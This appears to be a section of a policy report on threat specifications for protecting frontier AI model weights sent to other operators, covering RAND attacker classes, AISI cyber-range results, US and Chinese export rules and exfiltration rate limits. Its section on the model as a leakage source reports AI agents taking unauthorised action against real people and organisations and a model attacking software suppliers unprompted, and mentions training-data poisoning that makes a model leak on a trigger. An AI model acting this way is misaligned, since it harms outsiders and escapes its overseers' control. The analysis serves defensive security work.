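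RAND then asked experts how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, showed them draft scores, collected objections and held workshops to debate them in person. RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

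The benchmark first includes a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for the attack it blocks. Eight of the attack vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and above 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals could reasonably leave out defences against them. If the specification then changes from criminals to intelligence agencies, the company needs defences it has never considered.

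Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so the specification should cover all nine categories even if its author dismisses some of them.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The scores carefully summarize expert opinion, but they are not measured success rates. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about the subjects that matter most when weights go to someone else's building: physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and what OC4 and OC5 can do.

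RAND's scoring also assumes that the victim is an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, plus whatever specific defence the attack is meant to overcome. A score of 4 for an OC4 attack therefore doesn't measure how often that attack would work against an SL4 facility. An attack also counts as successful even if it only helps the thief get closer to the weights. Someone writing a requirement that tolerates a 5% chance of theft cannot get that number from RAND's scores.

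The benchmarks have similar limits. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls them preliminary in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

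The attacker classes are therefore more useful than the benchmarks for a threat specification. With them, two parties can agree in a few lines on what the operator must withstand, without agreeing on which security measures will achieve it. The main change needed is to OC3, which combines criminals with insiders because the two cost about the same to defend against. A specification should describe them separately, since an operator might stop one and miss the other.

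### Attackers that a transfer adds

RAND wrote its measures for AI companies that want to protect their own weights, but one of the five settings it considered was on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model. The other four were training, research, internal use and public access over the internet. None of the five covers moving weights from one place to another.

The benchmark therefore only partly covers couriers and carriers. Its list of attack vectors includes wiretaps, physical access to devices in other places and vendors with access to information, and from SL2 upwards it requires encryption in transit. But a courier can be delayed at a border, and a parcel can sit overnight in a warehouse belonging to a company that neither party hired. The specification has to state how long the attackers could hold the drive and whether they could also get the key.

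RAND covers the receiving operator's staff better, because it places insiders in OC3. But the developer did not hire these staff and may not be allowed to see their background checks. Landlords, maintenance firms and cleaning companies bring in more people. Whoever writes the requirement should decide how many of these people to assume could collude, because a rule that two employees must approve every action fails if the same attacker bribes both.

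Seizure by police is harder to classify. RAND's attack vectors include an armed break-in and a military takeover, but police with a warrant need neither. They can remove the servers openly, with the operator's help, and keep them for years. If the machines lose the decryption keys when the power goes off, the police may get only encrypted drives. A specification that ignores seizure gives the operator no reason to set up the machines this way.

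A host government may also leave the machines where they are and order the operator to give it access. RAND's human intelligence category comes close to covering this, since it includes pressure on an organisation and access that the organisation approves. However, most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is stealing the weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services have a history of acting against organisations on their own soil, but it does not offer a separate security level for those companies. The law may limit what a host government can order, but a threat specification should describe what the government could physically do.

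RAND's security levels assume that the organisation holding the weights wants to protect them, so they leave out an operator that breaks its agreement. An operator that decides to copy the weights for its own use controls the guards, the cameras and the logs, so adding more of these would not help the developer much. The specification has to state whether the operator's management counts as an attacker, because that determines whether the operator can hold the keys.

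### Attackers with AI tools

Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI to help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures what models can do by letting them attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range where the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. Both networks were poorly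 protected, and nobody was defending them.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

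Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives its median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429.

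Judged only by time and money, all of these runs fit within OC1, RAND's class for amateurs with $1,000 and several days. A specification that required protection only against someone with that budget would once have covered just simple attacks. Read literally, it now covers an attacker who can take over a network that AISI designed to be hard.

But an ordinary amateur could not easily repeat the result. AISI switched off the safeguards that make public versions of the models refuse such requests. The network also had no security staff to respond to alarms, and some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The goal was to take control of the research section's Windows machines, so the test did not measure whether a model could get terabytes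 of weights out unnoticed.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

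Safeguards on closed models may not keep this ability from amateurs for long. AISI found that two recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. If the gap stays that short, ordinary criminals could have tools like the ones AISI tested within a year.

Money and staff used to be reasonable measures of an attacker because skilled hackers were scarce and expensive. An attacker can now buy some of that skill as computing time. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research behind the two earlier ranges, compared seven models released over 18 months and found that performance rose with the computing power a model could use, without plateauing. Staff numbers also matter less because one person can run many copies of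 a model at once.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that rate held through a two-year transfer agreement, the length would grow roughly 34-fold. AISI cautions that the trend is not a forecast and that it has few tasks at the longest lengths. Even at the slower rate it had estimated three months earlier, one doubling every eight months, the length would grow eightfold over the agreement.

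A better specification describes the work the attackers can do, such as "the equivalent of ten experienced professionals working for six months, using the tools of 2024." This description keeps its meaning when prices fall, but more people will be able to reach that standard each year, so the author has to keep reassessing who they are. The requirement could instead assume that the attackers have the best AI tools available on the day of each assessment. This keeps the requirement current, but the operator cannot know in advance how much it will cost to meet.

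Defenders can buy the same tools. In July 2026 AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for wrong settings on their own research platform. One model found a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other users' data, and the search cost less than £150. AISI writes that the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. An operator that runs such searches every week may stay ahead of a thief with similar tools, as long as it fixes what it finds. Haigh advises dealing with flaws within hours instead of days.

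### The model as a possible source of leakage

A model that can run programs and use a network has some of an employee's abilities. An outsider might trick it into misusing them, an attack RAND lists as AI-specific. Someone could also tamper with its training data so that it leaks information when it receives a certain signal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss such tampering as a way to steal research secrets, and add that an internal AI assistant may show confidential material to staff who have no right to see it.

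A model may also do harm without an attacker's instructions. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings concern attacks on outsiders, and neither shows a model copying its own weights out of a facility.

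RAND's 38 attack vectors do not include a model that acts on its own. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked research on AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on as the fifth most cost-effective priority. For a transfer, the simplest approach is to treat the model as an insider with every permission the operator has given it. The operator can then meet the requirement by giving the model fewer permissions, without having to determine what goals the model might have.

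### Who should write the specification

The operator has to build the defences, so it usually has a reason to describe a weak attacker. The developer knows what the model can do and what its loss would cost, but it also wants the deal to go ahead. RAND points out that one security team's unusual view of the threat can have consequences far beyond its own company.

Governments are better placed than companies to judge what state attackers can do. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that bases its specification on news reports will probably underestimate such attackers. *AI Security Priorities* therefore proposes that governments share classified threat information with AI laboratories.

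The government of the developer's country should choose the class of attacker, and the developer should add what it knows about the model and the site. The operator may comment on cost and feasibility but should not be able to veto the choice of attacker. But a government may play down what it or its allies would do to get the weights, so someone outside the government should at least ask why the specification leaves out a particular state.

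### What stays classified

Most of a specification can be public. RAND published its attacker classes in 2024, and an intelligence agency learns little from reading that a facility is designed to resist 100 specialists with $10 million. Publishing the terms also lets customers and other governments see what attacks an operator claims its facility can withstand.

Some details need protection, including the names of groups planning a theft, the unpublished flaws those groups know about and the sources of this information. If a government writes that a certain network switch is unsafe, the attackers may realise that someone has been watching them. Weaknesses that testers find at a particular site should also stay secret, at least until the operator has fixed them.

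An operator without clearance to read classified material can still comply if the government turns that material into a design assumption. For example, the government can tell the operator to assume that attackers already control any one network device, without revealing which device prompted the rule. The operator then builds a network that stays secure if any one device is compromised.

Governments have long handled electronic eavesdropping in a similar way. The strictest limits on the signals equipment may give off are classified, but an office can buy equipment that an approved laboratory has tested against them. Testers with clearance can also use the secret methods on the whole facility and tell the operator what to fix without fully explaining how they got in.

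The drawback is that the operator has to trust assumptions it cannot check. Officials who don't pay for the defences may add precautions just to be safe, and the operator has no evidence to challenge them. An independent reviewer with clearance could examine the secret material and judge whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### How often to revise it

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). After the result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget. That would include some analyses less than a year old.

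A review every six months seems reasonable for the parts of a specification that concern software and AI tools. The author should also review the specification after events such as a publicly available model solving a harder range, researchers breaking a chip that the facility relies on, or a theft from a similar site. Physical threats change more slowly, so a yearly review is probably enough unless the political situation changes.

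An operator cannot rebuild its data centre twice a year, so the agreement needs a deadline for meeting each new version of the specification. It should also set out what the operator does in the meantime, such as disconnecting the model from outside networks or not running it until the work is finished. Without a deadline, the operator can keep following the old specification until the agreement ends.

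### An example for an allied data centre

Suppose a developer wants to run its newest model in a commercial data centre in an allied country, where a local company owns the building and the servers. The specification could read as follows:

> The facility must stop the attackers described here from obtaining a usable copy of the weights, whole or in parts. They work for a foreign intelligence service and have the equivalent of 100 specialists in hacking, espionage and physical entry, one year, $10 million for this operation, a stock of unpublished software flaws, and the best AI tools available on the date of each assessment. They begin with a working login to the operator's office network and the help of any one employee or contractor, including a server administrator. They can intercept every network link outside the building, hold a courier's package for 48 hours, spend 30 minutes alone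 with any one server, and tamper with one supplier's equipment or software before delivery. They can also send requests to the model and misuse any permission the model has. They prefer to stay unnoticed but will accept discovery once the copy is out. Their chance of success in any year must not exceed 5%. This specification excludes military force, orders from the host government, and a decision by the operator's management to take the weights.

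Most of the figures follow from the choice of OC4. Choosing OC5 would have pushed the facility towards SL5, for which RAND requires completely isolated weight storage and puts security above keeping the service running. A commercial data centre with customers online would struggle to accept those terms. If the developer's government believes that a leading power would make this model a top-priority target, it may be better not to send the model to such a facility.

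The requirement deliberately gives the attackers the login, the insider and the supplier from the first day. RAND's definition of OC4 leaves open whether they start with these advantages, so without this provision an operator could count on the year attackers would need to acquire them. Assuming one insider rather than two is also a compromise. Protection against two would be stronger, but many ordinary controls depend on two employees not conspiring.

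The 5% is illustrative, and no test could confirm it directly, because nobody can run hundreds of year-long intelligence operations against one building. But to set a figure at all, the parties have to admit that they accept some risk and argue about how much.

The last sentence of the specification may be the most important for the developer because it shows that the required defences do not have to work against the host government or the operator's own management. An alliance and a contract make those threats less likely, but before sending the weights, the developer has to decide whether that is enough.

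## What have governments required when weights cross a border?

A developer and a recipient can write a specification like that one into their contract, and a government can also make security a condition of letting the weights leave the country. The United States published a detailed rule of this kind in January 2025, never enforced it, and withdrew it in November 2026. Its clauses still show how officials can turn "store the weights securely" into legal duties.

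### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. US law distinguishes three kinds of movement. An export sends an item out of the United States by any means, including a network connection. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or for what purpose, within a single foreign country.

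If a developer in California uploads its weights to a data centre it owns in Ireland, that is an export. Later copying them from Ireland to Japan is a reexport, even though nothing passes through the United States. Giving the Irish copy to a local company is an in-country transfer, even if the drive stays in the same rack.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export", unless that person has permanent residence. A developer may therefore need a licence to share such technology or code with foreign engineers in its own office.

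Most exports need no licence. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and whether an export needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Before 2025, the list had no entry specifically for model weights.

### The entry for closed weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created classification 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model that uses one trillion parameters for every token would therefore cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

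6 × 10¹² parameters × (1.7 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would review every application under a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS justified the worldwide scope by arguing that some risk remains even with a vetted recipient in an allied country with strong export controls. Thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

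The rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published model, since a thief would gain little from them. It placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or API, so developers could keep serving foreign customers from machines in the United States.

The largest exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, was for allies. It let a company receive weights without a licence if the company, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all located in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The presumption of denial would probably never have affected a transfer between an American developer's offices in California and Dublin.

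In other respects the control went further than a ban on sending files abroad. Many foreign developers train on chips that depend on US technology, so BIS also claimed authority over some weights produced outside the United States. The wording of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* comes from controls on factory goods and applies to weights produced by "a complete plant" or a major component of one. BIS also warned cloud companies about transfers within the United States. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, a US provider that trained a model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handed over the weights was to treat this as a warning sign that the weights might go abroad.

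### Where a vetted operator could keep the weights

The security conditions were in a separate part of the rule, BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They applied to validated end users, which were data centre operators that BIS had vetted in advance so they could receive controlled chips without applying for a licence each time. In return, the operators accepted conditions on their chips, staff and any advanced weights they held.

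Under paragraph 12, companies based in the United States or a listed partner were eligible if they met the supplement's standards. Companies based elsewhere could qualify, though some needed an arrangement between their government and the US government. China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau were excluded.

Paragraph 8 let the operator store 4E091 weights only in the United States, in a listed partner or, under two conditions, in most other countries. In those other countries, a company from the United States or a listed partner had to own or operate the facility, and the facility had to meet paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 by 15 January 2026. An American cloud company could therefore have held weights in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have held them in its own building.

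Limits on location and ownership are prescriptive and easy to check from a company register, but they are a rough substitute for security. A well-guarded Brazilian data centre may protect weights better than a poorly guarded American one, although ownership does show which government can give orders to the parent company. The previous section's example excluded orders from the host government because the operator couldn't be expected to defeat them, whereas BIS dealt with the same problem by limiting who could own the operator.

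### The security clauses, sorted

Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 contain most of what an engineer or security manager would have had to do.

| Paragraph | What the operator had to do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Meet the FedRAMP High baseline and nine further named controls | Mostly prescriptive |
| 14(a) | Classify advanced weights as high-impact for confidentiality, integrity and availability | Prescriptive |
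| 14(b) | Have an accredited assessor attest to compliance every year | Prescriptive |
| 14(c) | Have procedures to prevent and deal with the seizure of chips | Management-based |
| 14(d) | Install mechanisms that detect and defeat tampering | Performance, with no measure |
| 14(e) | Base defence plans on analysis of threats, vulnerabilities, probabilities and consequences | Management-based |
| 14(f) | Have no windows in server core areas | Prescriptive |
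| 14(f) | Run a guard patrol at all hours, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response | Prescriptive, with one performance figure |
| 15(a) | Follow named US government guidance on securing AI systems | Prescriptive |
| 15(b) | Log how people use the systems | Prescriptive |
| 15(c) | Store weights on devices that no other organisation uses | Prescriptive |
| 15(c) | Work out the output rate each interface needs and make it impossible to exceed | Management-based, then performance |
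| 15(c) | Allow only narrow access where the weights could leave within six months | A performance test that triggers a prescriptive measure |
| 18 | Plan how to vet staff, and run a programme against insider threats | Management-based |
| 18 | Keep people with certain past employers from entering unescorted | Prescriptive |

FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest baseline, with around 400 controls. Many of these let the operator set details, such as how often to review accounts. One of the nine additional controls required testers to try to get past the building's physical entry controls. This test, which may have been the most useful of the nine, resembles the mock attacks at nuclear plants on a much smaller scale.

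The high rating for availability is harder to defend. Under the baseline, an operator that must avoid outages keeps backups and an alternative site, and each backup of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. RAND's strictest security level prioritizes protection over availability. BIS rated the two equally, which makes sense for hospital records but not for model weights, because the developer already has the original.

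The ban on windows has the strengths and limits of a prescriptive rule. An inspector can check it quickly, and it removes one way to enter the building and one way to see the equipment. But a data centre can comply with it and still leave a loading bay unlocked. BIS also added three sections of a Defense Department construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence, and these sections have the same strengths and limits.

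The tampering clause has the opposite problem. It states a result, as a performance requirement should, but doesn't specify an attacker or a test. A tamper-evident sticker protects against a curious technician but not against a laboratory with a month to work on the server. An assessor would have had little basis for rejecting either the sticker or a far more expensive measure.

### A 15-minute response and a ten-minute barrier

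A 15-minute response stops a thief only if the thief needs more than 15 minutes to finish after the alarm sounds, but the supplement did not specify how long the barriers had to hold.

Suppose the alarm sounds as the thief crosses the fence, and the doors and racks beyond it delay the thief by ten minutes. If the guards arrive exactly at the 15-minute limit, the facility has complied with the clause, but the thief took the drives five minutes earlier. In the earlier hypothetical data centre, the thief needed 14 minutes from the first cut in the fence, so a 15-minute response would have been too slow there even with a perfect fence sensor.

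To catch this thief, the operator would need either guards who arrive in less than ten minutes or barriers that hold for more than five extra minutes. If checking the alarm adds two minutes to the guards' 15-minute response, the barriers must hold for more than 17 minutes in total. A requirement that the delay after the first alarm exceed the response time would have closed this gap and let the operator choose how. If the guards arrive too late, the weights are protected only if the stolen drives are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere.

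An operator could choose a patrol instead of an alarm, but this option is even weaker because the clause did not set how often the guard had to pass each point. If a guard passes the server hall door once an hour, and a thief arrives at a random time and needs ten minutes there, the chance that they meet is 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

### The clauses on output rates

The strongest part of the supplement concerns data leaving over a network. For each interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to determine the rate at which the interface needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, then monitor its outgoing traffic and cap it at that rate.

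The operator chose the limit on the data rate and then had to meet it, but could decide how. It could limit the rate in software, on a network card or with a slow physical link. A tester can check the limit by trying to send data faster. This is much closer to a true performance requirement than a rule that specifies a firewall.

The next requirement, a six-month test, allowed fast interfaces but limited their use. If the weights could leave through an interface within six months at its permitted rate, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of requests, such as asking the model a question or adjusting it with new data. The operator also had to secure those interfaces against model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model through its answers.

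Some of the operator's own equipment would fail the test if it were read literally. The link that loads the weights from storage into the accelerators has to carry the whole file in minutes, so it fails the six-month test by a wide margin. It also has to carry the weights themselves, not just answers to questions. An operator would have had to argue that an internal link is not an "interface" under the clause, or put the storage behind a gateway that releases weights only to approved machines. The gateway is more secure, because without it an administrator could copy weights inside the building without limit.

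The clause also does not specify whom the limit must stop. A software limit may stop an intruder with a stolen customer login but not an administrator who can change the settings. BIS required that the interface be "unable to exceed" its rate, which a strict assessor could have read as ruling out any limit that one employee can switch off.

### Staff, and the missing attacker

Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The operator had to deny unescorted entry to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, or for companies on US blacklists. Former employees of other companies from those countries needed additional checks on their remaining ties.

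Inspectors can easily check these rules because past employers are easy to look up, but the rules do not cover an administrator with a clean record who takes a bribe. The insider-threat programme in the same paragraph, which followed guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was meant to deal with such people. The operator had to plan and run the programme, but no clause specified how many dishonest employees the facility had to withstand, or whether one of them could be an administrator.

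All of Supplement No. 10 has the same omission. Paragraph 14(e) required the operator to assess an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunities, but let the operator choose the adversary. Reactor owners, by contrast, have to plan against the attacker that their regulator describes. An operator could have written a thorough analysis of burglars and criminal hackers, and its assessor could have confirmed that the analysis existed. The rules on staff and ownership show that BIS was concerned about foreign intelligence services, but it did not specify a level of attack that a facility had to resist.

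The supplement also covered transit between buildings in less detail. It required the operator to draw up a shipment security plan with the chip provider, including a chain of custody and a report of any loss within 30 days. The operator also had to track and secure other export-controlled items in transit, which would have included 4E091 weights on a courier's drive, and report anomalies to BIS. But the supplement's paragraph on transit set no specific measures for protecting such a drive.

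The supplement was mostly prescriptive, with some peripheral management-based duties and a small but central performance requirement. That mixture is reasonable, but the prescriptive parts don't state which attacker they are meant to defend against, so nobody can tell how much protection they provide together.

### In force but not enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, or until 15 January 2026 for the security paragraphs. On 13 May 2025, before either deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

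GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, examines the effect of that announcement. The department had published two versions, a web page that described the rescission as "announced" and a PDF that described it as "initiated". The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect until the department finished rescinding it. It also found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

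For 18 months, sending the largest closed models abroad without a licence or an exception was formally unlawful, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce the rule. During that time, a company got no legal benefit from building a facility to the supplement's standards, and took a small risk by ignoring them that a later administration would start enforcing the rule.

### The letters to Anthropic

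On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter restricting two of Anthropic's closed models, Mythos and Fable. It required Anthropic to get a licence for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The order covered every foreign person, anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Press reports said another US company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

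Anthropic answered that it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for transactions that would otherwise not require one. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulation 15 CFR 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence service.

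Both grounds are open to challenge. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, but the June letter treated access to a model through a programming interface as an export. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter applied worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

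The department wanted to stop people from using the models, whether or not anyone sent them the weights. 4E091 was still in the regulations that month, but it would not have achieved this because it covered only weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule had deliberately not restricted remote access.

A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Mondaq analysis places the second letter one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

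The analysis mentions no security standard in either letter. The exemption depended on who the partner was. Officials may have looked at the partners' security in private, but companies hoping to join the group had no published test to prepare for. The department can issue letters quickly, and it could relax this one within two weeks, but letters are a poor way to set lasting conditions because other developers and recipients can't read them in advance and design their facilities to comply.

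### The rescission of November 2026

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that it had never enforced them. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day it was published in the Federal Register.

Accounts of the rule's dates vary, mostly because they refer to different steps. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives 15 November as the date BIS issued the rule, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the 16th as the date the agency filed it for public inspection. The department had announced the rescission but not carried it out in May 2025, though some writers date the rescission to that month.

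Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions BIS removed: 4E091, along with the claim over foreign-made weights, the licence exception for allies and the authorisation for validated data centres. Supplement No. 10 set the conditions of that authorisation, so it no longer binds any operators. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the old rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its control on foreign-made chips, neither of which controls weights.

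The new rule mainly restricts computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries remote use of more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's own summary does not name.

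The new rule covers models only indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, an exporter may need a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. That duty depends on who benefits from the computing power and does not require anyone to secure model weights. WilmerHale also reports a new power to inform individual companies that they need a licence for specified items, so the department has kept the method it used in June.

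### China's draft controls

China began to control the export of its own models a month before the US rescission. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of restricted technologies. Of these, 14 would be banned from export and 26 would require a licence (ChinaTalk, 2026). The draft was open for comment for a month, but from the day of the announcement companies had to register any export of the listed technologies before making it, including exports already under way.

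For large AI models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, architecture designs and methods for training or running the model efficiently. It would cover a model that meets any one of three tests:

| Test | Which Chinese models meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | None released by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
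| At least two trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 |
| "Global leading" capability, meaning a worldwide top-ten place in public evaluations | Unclear, because the draft names no ranking and a place on one narrow measure may be enough |

The first test uses the same figure as 4E091. The second matters more in China because many developers there build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which keeps the number of training operations low. A developer could avoid the second test by keeping its model just under two trillion parameters. Technology that is already public is exempt, so a company can also escape the control by publishing its weights before the rule is final.

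A Chinese company must register when it sells or licenses a listed technology abroad, or when the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. A change of owner or controller can therefore count as an export of weights even if the file stays on the same drive. The ministries can later require registration in other cases. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company copying weights to its own data centre in another country. The registration form has a field for exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk think may cover sharing within a corporate group.

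The form also records the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. None of the fields ChinaTalk describes covers how the recipient will protect the weights. Chinese officials could still attach security conditions to individual licences once the catalogue is final. As drafted, the system gives the government a record of where the technology goes and a chance to refuse the transfer.

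### Which rule applies now

Since 19 November 2026, no standing US export rule has set security conditions for sending closed weights abroad. The Chinese draft doesn't set any either, at least in public. Sanctions and controls on military end uses still prohibit transfers to some recipients, but they don't require permitted recipients to take security measures. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to protect them adequately, whether or not the weights cross a border.

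Security conditions for a transfer therefore have to come from the contract, or from a government that negotiates them case by case. Such a contract could reuse parts of Supplement No. 10. The dedicated devices and the output-rate limits are worth keeping almost unchanged. The 15-minute response needs a matching figure for how long the defenses must delay an attacker, and the threat analysis needs to use an attacker defined by someone other than the operator.

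The supplement's penalties are harder for a developer to copy. BIS could have responded to a breach by revoking the operator's status and denying it more chips, which a data centre cannot go long without. A developer can sue for damages, but once the weights have leaked, its strongest threat is probably to withhold the next model.

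## How can the required result be stated in numbers?

An operator that has to keep a thief from copying the weights within six months needs to know how fast its network may send data. The limit comes from one division:

output rate = size of the weights ÷ extraction time

One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, and six months (182.5 days) is about 15.8 million seconds, so the limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. Most home internet connections can send data many times faster. If the facility never exceeds this rate, sending a full copy out over the network would take at least six months.

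The formula covers only theft over a network. For theft of a drive, the numbers to set are the delay and response times discussed earlier.

### How many bytes the thief needs

A thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises operators to assume that half a byte per parameter is enough, even if the developer stores the weights at higher precision. It also says that a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a quarter of the bytes is enough, the limit falls to about 16 kilobytes a second.

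*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that compression can greatly reduce the number of bytes an attacker has to move, so the size in the formula needs a safety margin. RAND suggests assuming an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less.

For a one-terabyte model, the limits in kilobytes a second are:

| Extraction time | Thief needs the whole file | Thief needs a quarter | Thief needs a tenth |
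|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 95 | 24 | 9.5 |
| Six months | 63 | 16 | 6.3 |
| One year | 32 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Two years | 16 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

An agreement should therefore state the number of bytes as well as months. The six-month test in BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, the withdrawn Supplement No. 10, gave only the months, so an operator could have used the full file size and allowed itself ten times the rate that RAND's margin would permit.

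The limit should also apply to the facility's total output. BIS tested each interface separately, so an operator could have run ten interfaces at just under 63 kilobytes a second each and sent out a terabyte in about 18 days. RAND's benchmark for SL4, the level meant to stop most intelligence agencies, calls for a hardware-enforced cap on the combined output of all connections, for example by using cables that cannot carry more. RAND's example is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model. A full copy would take 20 years at that rate. RAND says that setting this threshold accurately needs more research.

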